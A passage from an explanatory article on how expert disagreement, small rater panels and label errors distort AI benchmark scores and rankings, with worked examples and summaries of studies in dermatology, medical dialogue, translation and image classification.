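Richie and colleagues then made some raters stricter than others. This helped the model because it learned a threshold between the two raters, so it agreed with each of them more than they agreed with each other. The model beat the raters in 46 of the 54 combinations of settings. All eight losses came when the researchers hid information from the model that the raters used, and in seven of those the model also chose its answers partly at random. Because the researchers picked the settings, these results do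 not show how often real systems win. But a system that sees only an X-ray is at the same disadvantage as the losing models when it competes with radiologists who also know the patient's history.

Some papers still claim that expert disagreement caps the score an AI system can earn. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) calls human annotations a "clear upper bound" on performance. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.17 between two human readers and concludes that it "caps everything". Yet the five AI models in that study had kappas of 0.17 to 0.26 with one of those readers, a professional annotation team, so all five were at or above the supposed cap. The paper's stronger argument is that nobody can validate a judge against labels on which people agree so little.

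Elangovan and colleagues offer a different defence. They accept that models sometimes score above the human agreement rate, but point out that this can happen by chance when agreement is low, because scores on 100 disputed items vary widely. They also argue that at an agreement rate of 0.6, the expected accuracy is 60% "regardless of whether humans or machines are classifying data".

Luck could explain one such win, but not the result of Richie and colleagues, whose model led by 0.09 on average over 100 runs. Elangovan and colleagues' own data also contain a win that is hard to explain by luck. On 1,507 SNLI sentence pairs with an agreement rate of 0.6, Mistral Large scored 64%, about three standard errors above the expected 60%. It was still no better than people at the task as a whole, because it scored 81% on the unanimous pairs, where the expected accuracy was close to 100%. Elangovan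 and colleagues are therefore right to warn that disputed items can hide a weak model, even though the 60% is not a limit.

### What a system that knows the consensus would score

Suppose that on every item of a yes-or-no benchmark, 60% of all experts would give one answer and 40% the other. Call the more popular answer the consensus. The benchmark's builders ask five experts about each item and record the majority label. The panel picks the consensus if three, four or five of its members do, and the chance of that is

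0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

A system that always gives the consensus therefore scores 68.3%. A single expert from outside the panel gives the consensus only 60% of the time, and scores

0.6 × 0.683 + 0.4 × 0.317 = 0.537

or 53.7%. The same calculation for other panel sizes gives these scores:

| Experts who make the key | System that always gives the consensus | Single outside expert |
|---|---|---|
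| 1 | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 53.7% |
| 11 | 75.4% | 55.1% |
| 101 | 98% | 60% |
| Very large panel | 100% | 60% |

Disagreement between individual experts does not cap the system's score, which can reach 100% even though two experts agree with each other only 52% of the time. The small panel lowers the score, because with five experts the answer key differs from the consensus on nearly a third of the items, and the system loses a point on each.

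A system that knows nothing about the particular five experts cannot average more than 68.3% on this benchmark, because the consensus is always the best guess at what they chose. On 100 items, luck could move the score by 9 points either way. A score well above 68.3% on thousands of items would suggest that the system had seen the answer key or learned the panel's habits, or that the experts were less divided than the benchmark's builders thought.

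These figures apply when the experts answer independently, the panel and the outside expert come from the same population, and every item has the same 60–40 split. In a real benchmark the split varies, so the limit is an average over items. The figures also depend on the system being able to work out the consensus. Training on labels from many experts helps because individual mistakes tend to cancel out, but the system also needs the information the experts used to answer.

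A more general version needs neither the 60–40 split nor yes-or-no questions. Let p_k be the share of experts who give answer k to an item. Two randomly chosen experts agree with probability Σ p_k², where Σ sums over all the answers. A system that gives the most popular answer agrees with one random expert with probability p_max, the largest of the shares. Since no share is larger than p_max,

Σ p_k² ≤ p_max × Σ p_k = p_max

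The system therefore agrees with an expert at least as often as another expert does. The two rates are equal only if the experts are unanimous or split evenly among the answers they give.

Agreement with a random expert is limited to the average of p_max, which is higher than the experts' agreement with each other. This limit is hard to measure with few raters, as Inoshita (2026) found in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*. The study used GoEmotions, a collection of online comments, each labelled for emotion by about 3.4 people on average. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimated error rate of an ideal system ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the statistical method.

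That range is wide enough to change the conclusion about a classifier. Inoshita's estimates of how much of one classifier's error was unavoidable ran from 38% to 103%, and a figure above 100% would mean that the classifier had beaten the limit. To avoid circular results, Inoshita estimated the limit from one group of raters and scored the classifier against another. The only claim that passed every check was that at least about 33% of this classifier's errors were unavoidable.

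### Accuracy against an unseen truth

Expert consensus can be wrong, as it was for many of the skin growths that dermatologists compared with tissue samples. If each item has a true answer that nobody has recorded, a system's agreement with experts does not directly measure how often it is right. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) shows that agreement can still put limits on the system's true accuracy.

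They begin with the people. Two raters who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that if one rater is right about an item, the other is at least as likely to be right as usual. For two raters who are each right with probability a, the chance that both are right is then at least a², so

a ≤ √(agreement between raters)

If raters agree on 81% of items, their average accuracy is at most 90%. With more than two raters, agreement is the average over all pairs. The strict version of the bound also pairs each rater with themselves, which counts as perfect agreement and raises the limit. Leaving out those pairs gives a tighter bound, but the proof guarantees it only if the raters are equally accurate.

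For the model, Xu and colleagues use its ordinary score against the raters' combined answers. Errors in those answers can make the score too high or too low. The researchers assume that where a combined answer is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true answer as any particular wrong one. On a yes-or-no task, the model then loses at least as many points from these errors as it gains, so its true accuracy is no lower than its score.

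If the model's lower limit is above the people's upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average rater. Xu and colleagues applied this test to published results on film-review sentiment (SST) and on SNLI:

| Task | Average rater is right at most (tighter to strict bound) | Best model is right at least | Confidence that the model is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 5 classes | 66.0% to 79.0% | 59.1% | – |
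| Sentiment, 2 classes | 93.9% to 96.0% | 97.1% | 62% |
| SNLI, 3 classes | 87.9% to 90.4% | 91.9% | 99.99% |

The confidence figures, from the 2021 preprint, use the tighter bound and allow for the limited number of test items. The chance that either bound is off by more than t because of sampling is at most e^(−2Nt²), where N is the number of items. SNLI has 10,000 test items, so even a small lead gives high confidence. A lead of 3.2 points on the two-class sentiment test gives only 62% confidence because that test has just 1,821 items.

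Neither figure accounts for the risk that the assumptions are false. Both assumptions held when Xu and colleagues checked them on two artificial tasks with known answers, in which ten online workers named the most common colour or shape in each of 100 pictures. When the workers' combined answer about shapes was wrong, the better of two models was right 89% of the time and the weaker one 58%.

But these models had learned from computer-generated pictures, not from the workers' answers. The SST and SNLI models learned from human labels, so they had more chance to pick up the raters' mistakes. If a model often repeats the mistakes in the answer key, its score overstates its accuracy and the test can wrongly certify it. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true answers to check the assumptions. In dermatology, that could mean taking tissue samples from some growths. This is harder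 for SNLI because some sentence pairs have more than one defensible answer.

A stronger assumption gives an estimate instead of a limit. *TripScore* (2025), a paper on AI travel planners, assumes that all raters are equally accurate and that their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers. If a rater is right with probability r and there are K possible answers, two raters agree with probability

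r² + (1 − r)²/(K − 1)

The raters agreed 71.7% of the time on a question with three answers, which gives an r of about 0.84. A perfect model would therefore match a typical rater on 84% of items, well above the 72% rate at which the raters matched each other. The model in the study matched them on 60%, which implies that it was right about 69% of the time. If the raters shared mistakes, the 84% would be too high, and the 69% would be too low if the model did not share those mistakes.

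### When the expert helped to make the key

Comparisons between AI systems and experts often favour the experts, because the same experts also supplied the answer key. In the 60–40 example, an outside expert matches the five-person key 53.7% of the time. A panel member matches it 70.2% of the time, because their own vote decides the label whenever the other four split two to two. The panel member therefore scores higher than a system that always gives the consensus, which matches the key 68.3% of the time.

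*Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* shows how this can produce an apparent ceiling. The raters' combined ranking was the reference, so it had a perfect agreement of 1.0 "by construction" and no model could have beaten it.

*Leave-one-out scoring* removes the advantage. The evaluator excludes one expert's answers, makes a new key from the remaining experts' answers, and scores both the system and the excluded expert against it. The evaluator repeats this for each expert and averages the results. In the example, four experts remain, and if a coin toss breaks their ties, the system scores 64.8% and the expert 53.0%. Both scores are lower than with a five-person key because a smaller panel is noisier.

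A comparison can also favour the AI system if the system is scored against a pooled answer while people are scored against each other. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems rate scientific figures, one system came within one point of the raters' average 93.4% of the time. Two human raters came within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time. The paper warns that these percentages measure different things, since an average is steadier than one person's rating.

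*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) compares an AI judge's ratings of 168 images with the majority label of four people and with each person's own labels. The judge's kappa with the majority label was 0.73, higher than the kappa between any two of the people. Its kappa with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58, while pairs of people averaged 0.53. Most of the judge's apparent lead came from comparing it with the majority label.

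### Dermatologists and AI models on the same photographs

Dolphin and Knowles (2026) used leave-one-out scoring in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*. The photographs came from SCIN, a public collection of 5,033 cases that people photographed themselves, mostly with phones. Up to three dermatologists reviewed each case and listed up to three diagnoses, rating their confidence in each from 1 to 5.

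Dolphin and Knowles needed cases with three separate opinions. SCIN's public release has 716 cases reviewed by three dermatologists, and in 318 of these all three considered the photographs good enough to diagnose. But SCIN's publishers had merged the three dermatologists' diagnoses into one list without recording who made each one. The researchers reasoned that each dermatologist listed diagnoses from most to least confident, so a rise in confidence should mark the start of another dermatologist's list. For example, confidence ratings of 4, 2, 5, 3, 4 would split into (4, 2), (5, 3) and (4). This method produced three plausible lists for only 78 cases.

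The method tends to discard easy cases. If three dermatologists each give one diagnosis with a confidence of 5, the merged ratings are 5, 5, 5, with no rise in confidence to mark where one dermatologist's list ends and the next begins. The 78 remaining cases had more diagnoses and lower confidence than the 240 it discarded. The method may also split some lists in the wrong place.

For each case, Dolphin and Knowles set aside each dermatologist in turn and compared that person and three AI models with the other two. If the absent dermatologist had listed two diagnoses, each model could also give only two. These are the results when the models saw only the photographs:

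| Measure of agreement with the other two dermatologists | Absent dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis that at least one of them listed | 74.4% | 68.4% | 56.8% | 55.1% |
| First diagnosis is one that at least one of them listed | 58.1% | 55.1% | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Any diagnosis that both of them listed | 30.8% | 30.8% | 24.8% | 19.2% |
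| First diagnosis is their joint first choice | 28.6% | 29.1% | 21.8% | 17.1% |

Gemini 3 Flash tied with the dermatologists on the two strictest measures and trailed them by 3 to 6 points on the others. With only 78 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, so both the ties and the gaps are uncertain. About a tenth of Claude Sonnet 4.6's diagnoses did not fit SCIN's categories and automatically counted as wrong. Dolphin and Knowles estimate that this lowered the model's score on the strictest measure by about 5 points. They left out the three companies' most capable models because of cost and access.

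The selection of cases limits the finding more than the choice of models does. The dermatologists matched their colleagues' joint first choice only 28.6% of the time, and a weaker system is most likely to look as good as an expert on disputed cases like these. The study does not show how the models would have compared on the clearer cases the method discarded. It also measures agreement with dermatologists, not with the patients' actual conditions.

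When given the patient's age, symptoms and affected body part, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on all four measures, by up to 7 points, while Gemini 3 Flash got 3 to 5 points worse on all of them. A comparison with experts can therefore depend on what information the system receives as well as on who made the answer key.

### Scores relative to the experts' own agreement

Another way to treat people and systems alike is to divide the system's agreement with experts by the experts' agreement with each other. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025) propose this in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*. Seven resident physicians read 360 dialogues between a patient and a doctor. People played both roles in half of the dialogues, and an AI model played the doctor in the other half. Each physician and each AI model under test gave up to three diagnoses per dialogue.

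The researchers calculate *relative recall* from the share of dialogues in which two lists have at least one diagnosis in common. *Relative precision* uses the share of all possible pairs of diagnoses that match, which for a single diagnosis is just the share of dialogues on which the two agree. In its average form, relative recall is

average recall between the model and each physician / average recall between pairs of physicians

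A value above 1 means that the model agrees with physicians more than they agree with each other. There is also an "optimistic" form, which divides the model's best result with any physician by the worst result between any two physicians. A *hardness* setting H, from 0 to 1, mixes the two:

[(1 − H) × best + H × model's average] / [(1 − H) × worst + H × physicians' average]

Suppose a model shares a diagnosis with each physician in 58% of dialogues on average, and in 66% with the physician it agrees with most. Suppose also that two physicians share a diagnosis in 50% of dialogues on average, and in 36% for the pair that agrees least. The model's score is then 0.58/0.50, or 1.16, when H is 1, and 0.66/0.36, or 1.83, when H is 0.

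| Model | Relative precision, one diagnosis | Relative recall, three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| GigaChat-Max | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| Llama-405B | 0.88 | 0.92 |

These scores use the average form. Kopanichuk and colleagues consider the differences among the top three too small to be meaningful. They suggest that a model with an optimistic score above 1 deserves a place among the experts, but that threshold is very low. Every physician on the panel would pass it, because no physician's best result can be below the panel's worst.

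The average form is more informative and corrects for case difficulty, because hard dialogues lower both the numerator and the denominator. But a score above 1 does not show that a model diagnoses better than physicians. In the 60–40 example, a system that always gives the consensus matches a random expert 60% of the time, while two experts match 52% of the time. Its relative score is 0.60/0.52, or 1.15, the same as DeepSeek-V3's relative precision. A model can get that score by giving the most common opinion, even when that opinion is wrong.

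The scores also depend on a program that decides whether two differently worded diagnoses mean the same thing. It was right on 98% of its test pairs, but one published example counts pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the reproductive organs, as a match for interstitial cystitis, a bladder condition.

In half of the dialogues, the person playing the patient followed a script and knew which disease it described. The researchers could have tested both the models and the physicians more directly by checking their answers against that disease, but the published scores compare them only with the physicians' opinions.

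## Does disagreement raise or lower scores, and does it change rankings?

Models' scores rose by 7 to 10 points on average when Zhai and colleagues corrected Humanity's Last Exam. When Stutz and colleagues allowed for dermatologists' uncertainty, however, their classifiers' scores usually fell. Both results can be right, because a doubtful answer key makes a model lose points on some items and gain unearned points on others.

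### Points lost and points gained

Whether a score ends up too high or too low depends on which happens more often:

measured accuracy − true accuracy = share of items where the model matches a wrong key − share of items where the model is right and the key is wrong

Suppose a benchmark has 100 photographs of skin growths, and its answer key gives the wrong diagnosis for ten of them. If those ten errors are slips by tired raters, a good model may still diagnose all ten growths correctly. A model that diagnoses 90 of the 100 correctly, including those ten, scores only 80%, so the key understates its accuracy.

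Now suppose the ten are melanomas without dark pigment, which the raters mistook for harmless moles. A model trained on the same raters' labels may make the same mistake. If it matches the answer key on 90 photographs, including those ten, it scores 90% but classifies only 80 correctly.

An answer key can also overstate accuracy by treating a doubtful diagnosis as certain. Suppose each of 100 rashes is 70% likely to be eczema and 30% likely to be psoriasis, and the key lists all of them as eczema. A model that always answers "eczema" scores 100% but is right about 70 times, while one that always answers "psoriasis" scores 0% but is right about 30 times.

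The key's error rate alone does not show whether a score is too high or too low. Say a model scores 82% on yes-or-no items and 10% of the key's answers are wrong. Its true accuracy could be as low as 72%, if it repeats every wrong answer, or as high as 92%, if it repeats none. Two common assumptions give very different figures within that range:

- If the model's errors have nothing to do with the key's, its true accuracy is 90%, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.
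- If the model knows nothing about the truth beyond what the key contains, it is right on 90% of the items where it matches the key and 10% of the others. Its true accuracy is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, or about 76%.

Humanity's Last Exam was closer to the first case. Models matched the new answers far more often than the old ones on the items that specialists changed, though some of that gain came from clearer questions. The dermatology calculation assumes the second case. It estimates the probability of each diagnosis from the dermatologists' lists alone, so a classifier's answer never counts as evidence that the dermatologists were wrong. If the classifiers sometimes recognised a disease that the dermatologists missed, the adjusted scores are too low.

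### When wrong labels change the order of models

Independent errors in the answer key shrink the measured gap between two models. They usually don't change which model is expected to score higher, but they make it more likely that the weaker model will score higher by chance. Suppose two models with true accuracies of 90% and 88% answer 1,000 yes-or-no items and make unrelated mistakes. With a perfect key, the weaker model scores higher about 8% of the time. If 20% of the key's answers are wrong, the expected lead shrinks from 2 points to 1.2, and the weaker model scores higher about 20% of the time.

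More items would fix that problem, but they do not help when the errors favour one model. In this example, the key is wrong on 10 of 100 X-rays, and model B has learned the raters' mistakes:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 90 X-rays with a correct key | 79 | 83 |
| Right answers on the 10 X-rays with a wrong key | 9 | 1 |
| True accuracy | 88% | 84% |
| Measured accuracy | 80% | 92% |

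Model A is 4 points better and appears 12 points worse.

The best-known study of this effect, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), examined ten widely used datasets. A program flagged labels that did not fit a model's predictions, and five online workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five accepted it. On average, the workers rejected about half of the flagged labels.

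| Dataset | Contents | Wrong labels, at least |
|---|---|---|
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.9% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.8% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.9% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.9% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs of objects | 1.5% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Online messages | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.5% |
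| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |

The average is 3.3%. These are minimum figures because the workers saw only flagged items. When experts checked 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which would bring ImageNet's total to about 20%. But more than half of those images showed the labelled object and another one, so their labels were incomplete rather than wrong.

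Correcting ImageNet's labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 image classifiers. The ranking changed greatly only on the 1,428 images for which most workers had agreed on a better label. On those images, switching to the corrected labels moved the small network ResNet-18 from last place to first and the large network NASNet from first to 29th. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks are better at learning the labellers' typical mistakes, or that designers had tuned newer networks to score well on this test, but they did not determine which explanation is correct.

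Such images change the ranking on a whole benchmark only if there are enough of them. If w is the share of mislabelled images, then

corrected accuracy = w × accuracy on the mislabelled images + (1 − w) × accuracy on the rest

Suppose a small network leads a larger one by 20 points on the mislabelled images and trails it by 2 points on the rest. If w is the share of images that are mislabelled, the small network leads overall when 20w exceeds 2(1 − w), or when w is above about 9%. Northcutt and colleagues raised w in the real data by removing correctly labelled images at random. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when w rose from 2.9% to about 9%. On CIFAR-10, the small VGG-11 overtook VGG-19 when w rose by about 5 points. In both cases, anyone who relied on the original labels would have chosen the worse network.

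The researchers' method of finding errors may have exaggerated the effect. They used a ResNet-50 to flag ImageNet labels, and the "better label" was the one it suggested. Images on which ResNet-50 matched a wrong label were therefore less likely to be in the corrected set, and ResNet-50 rose from 20th place to 2nd on that set. The later audits of Humanity's Last Exam and ImageNet-Hard changed the rankings little or not at all. The apparent reversal between two Gemini versions on chest X-rays came almost entirely from one finding.

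### Rankings that depend on who the raters were

Even if the answer key has no clear mistakes, a different group of raters might have ranked the models differently. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scoring method meant to reduce this risk when people grade each system's outputs directly, for example as incorrect, partly correct or correct.

The method estimates each rater's error table in the same way as Dawid–Skene, and from these tables the probability of each grade for each output. Instead of recording only the most probable grade, it calculates

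expected credit = Σ (probability of a grade × value of that grade)

If incorrect, partly correct and correct outputs are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, an output with a 10% chance of being incorrect, a 30% chance of being partly correct and a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1, or 0.75. A majority vote would give it 1 if most raters called it correct. A system's score is the average credit across its outputs, and the researchers resample the outputs 1,000 times to get a 95% interval.

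*Ranking stability* is the average Kendall's tau between the original ranking of the systems and the rankings produced by random subsets of the raters. Four systems form six pairs, so if a subset swaps one neighbouring pair, five pairs keep their order and one reverses, which gives a tau of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A high average does not mean that the ranking is right, because sorting the systems alphabetically would give a perfect 1 whichever raters were picked.

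Bonagiri and colleagues argue that a majority vote is unstable whenever a single vote decides even one item. This holds only if two systems also have close scores, as their own data show. In QAGS, a collection of judgments about summaries with an average of three ratings per item, the raters disagreed on about a third of the items. Majority vote still produced the same order in every test, because the only two systems scored far apart, at 0.74 and 0.49.

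In simulations with six systems, expected credit helped most when many raters were unreliable. With 40% of raters answering adversarially, the typical error in a system's score was about 9 points under majority vote, 7 under expected credit and 6 under ordinary Dawid–Skene. Majority vote still ordered pairs of systems correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.8% for expected credit. In Bonagiri and colleagues' table, majority vote had the smaller score error in some cases, such as with only three ratings per item, although they write that expected credit's error was consistently lower.

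They also tested four real datasets. The last three columns give the typical spread in a system's rank when the raters changed, so lower is better:

| Dataset | Systems | Raters | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, chatbot replies | 6 | 65 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| ConvAbuse, abuse in conversations | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS, accuracy of summaries | 2 | 169 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
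| MSLR, medical summaries | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The gain on MT-Bench is real but modest, and the six chatbots ranked in the same order under majority vote and expected credit. The simpler choice of how to count ties mattered more. People had compared replies in pairs, and the researchers normally counted a tie as half a win. When they counted it as a full win, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of GPT-4.

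On the medical summaries, expected credit made the ranking less stable. The dataset had only 78 ratings from two people, with four to eight summaries per system, which is too little data to learn how reliable each rater is. Many expert datasets have similarly few raters, so their builders may benefit more from collecting additional labels than from finding a better way to combine them.

### More items or more raters?

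With a fixed budget, more raters per item means fewer items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used simulations to study this trade-off between N, the number of items, and K, the number of raters per item. Their simulator works in three steps:

1. It fits a statistical distribution to a real dataset, so that it can generate new items with realistic amounts of disagreement.
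2. For each of N items, it draws K ratings from the simulated raters and K answers from each of two models. Model A answers exactly as the population of raters would. Model B is a slightly distorted copy and so should score worse.
3. It repeats this many times and compares A's lead with the leads that appear when the two models' answers are shuffled together. A benchmark passes if chance alone would produce such a lead less than 5% of the time.

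*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes tests with budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels and up to 500 raters per item. The datasets cover toxic comments, the safety of 350 chatbot conversations (DICES), offensive text rated by people in 21 countries (D3code), and tweets about jobs.

The table shows the smallest budget that passed for each dataset and how the simulator divided it. Accuracy compares the model's majority answers with the raters', while total variation distance compares their full distributions of answers.

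| Dataset | Accuracy: items × raters | Total variation: items × raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 × 1 | about 8 × 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 × 1 | about 6 × 80 |
| D3code | 1,250 × 2 | about 7 × 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 × 1 | about 6 × 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 5 × 100 | about 1 × 240 |

Asking one or two raters about as many items as possible usually worked best for accuracy, while asking many raters about a few items worked best for comparing spreads. On every dataset, at least one measure could separate the models with 1,000 labels or fewer, almost always with more than 10 raters per item. Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few to capture people's range of opinion.

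Eight comments are still too few for a real benchmark. They can be enough in the simulation because model B is a uniformly distorted copy of model A. A real model might be worse only at recognising sarcasm, and eight comments might not include any. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try other kinds of model error or check the results by collecting new data.

Their other results also make the case for large panels less clear. On the real datasets, the confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest with one to eight raters per item. In one simulation of 2,500 labels on toxic comments, they counted how often model A scored better than model B. On accuracy, model A did so in 86% of runs with one rater per item, 70% with five and 41% with 100. The last figure is probably below half because 100 raters per item left only 25 items, on which the models often tied. On total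 variation, the figures were 86%, 78% and 82%, so 100 raters were better than five but no better than one.

An earlier simulation favoured large panels more strongly. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied ratings on a numerical scale, such as how toxic a comment is. With a fixed budget of 2,500 ratings, they found that as many as 100 raters per item could give more reliable comparisons than a smaller panel. This held when they measured the distance between each model's average rating and the raters' average. When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer, adding items helped more than adding raters.

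They also concluded that a test with 1,000 items needs at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings. This is far above the later figure of 1,000 labels, partly because the number needed depends on the measure and on how different the models are. A builder who expects two models to be close should not rely on the lower figure.

Both simulations treat every rating as coming from a new person. In practice, a strict rater affects every item they label. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) therefore resamples real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. In the toxicity data, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. Accounting for this raised the number of labels needed to separate two models from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for measures of the spread such as Jensen–Shannon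 distance.

The size of the difference between models mattered just as much. In DICES, where all 123 people rated every conversation, separating the models by accuracy took 5,000 labels when the researchers altered 30% of the weaker model's answers. When they altered 20%, even 50,000 labels were not enough.

### One budget of 1,000 labels, split two ways

An example shows why the best split depends on the measure. Suppose a benchmark has only yes-or-no items, and 60% of all raters would choose the same answer, the consensus, on each item. Model A gives the consensus answer on 90% of items and model B on 80%, and the two models depart from it independently of each other. The benchmark's builder can pay for 1,000 labels.

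| | 1,000 items, 1 rater each | 50 items, 20 raters each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the key contains the consensus | 60% | 81% |
| Expected accuracy of model A | 58% | 75% |
| Expected accuracy of model B | 56% | 69% |
| Expected lead of model A | 2.0 points | 6.3 points |
| Standard error of the lead | 1.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Chance that model A comes out ahead | about 89% | about 81% |

With 20 raters, the answer key is more accurate and the better model's expected lead is three times as large. But with so few items, the lead is much more uncertain, so the better model is less likely to get the higher score. If 90% of raters agreed with the consensus on each item, having more items would be an even greater advantage.

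The first split is therefore better for ranking the models but worse for judging how good each one is. Model A gives the consensus answer 90% of the time but scores 58%. Readers who saw that score without the number of raters would think a good model was barely better than a coin toss.

The result is different when the aim is to score models against the spread of answers. Suppose model C correctly predicts a 60–40 split on every item, and model D puts all its probability on the consensus. With one rater per item, every recorded split is 100–0 or 0–100, so model C's average soft accuracy (its overlap with the recorded split) is only 0.52, while the overconfident model D gets 0.60. With 20 raters per item, model C gets 0.91 and model D still gets 0.60. Adding items with one rater each would not reverse the first ranking, because model D's expected score is higher on every item.

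### When the raters are scarce experts

The simulations mostly use ordinary people's ratings of toxicity and safety, and no one has tested whether the recommended numbers hold for radiologists or pathologists. A hospital can rarely find 20 specialists for one image, let alone 100. The calculation also assumes that new items cost nothing. If each new item needs a biopsy to confirm the diagnosis, an extra reading may cost much less than an extra patient.

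The closest evidence from experts comes from translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three translators rating every output. The researchers then drew many smaller studies from these ratings and checked how often a second study agreed with all the significant differences found in the first.

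Rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. This agrees with the simulations for accuracy, although Riley and colleagues compared only one and two ratings and ranked systems by average error scores instead of spreads of answers. The translators often ordered the systems differently on a single document, where Kendall's tau averaged 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. Over all the documents that two translators shared, tau rose to 0.69 and 0.85. So experts who disagree about individual cases can still largely agree on which systems are better.

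Rankings were also much more stable when the same translator rated every system's version of a document, because a strict translator was then equally strict with all of them. In the German data, this roughly doubled the chance that a second study would agree with the first. A benchmark with a fixed answer key has the same benefit, because it grades every model against the same key.

A benchmark builder with few experts could also use extra readings on cases where the first two readers disagree. Suppose there is money for 1,000 readings, and two readers disagree on 22.5% of cases, the rate among the physicians who graded HealthBench. Five readings per case would cover 200 cases. Alternatively, two experts could each read 340 cases, for 680 readings. They would disagree on about 77 cases, and three more readings of each would take 231. Three more readings on 26 of the cases where the first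 two agreed would bring the total to 989.

Those 26 randomly chosen cases are needed because two readers can agree by chance. On an item where experts are divided 60–40, two of them will agree 52% of the time, and 16% of the time both will give the less popular answer. If the builder treated every agreed case as settled, the benchmark would understate how often experts disagree. Since the 26 are about a tenth of the agreed cases, each should count as about ten when estimating that rate.
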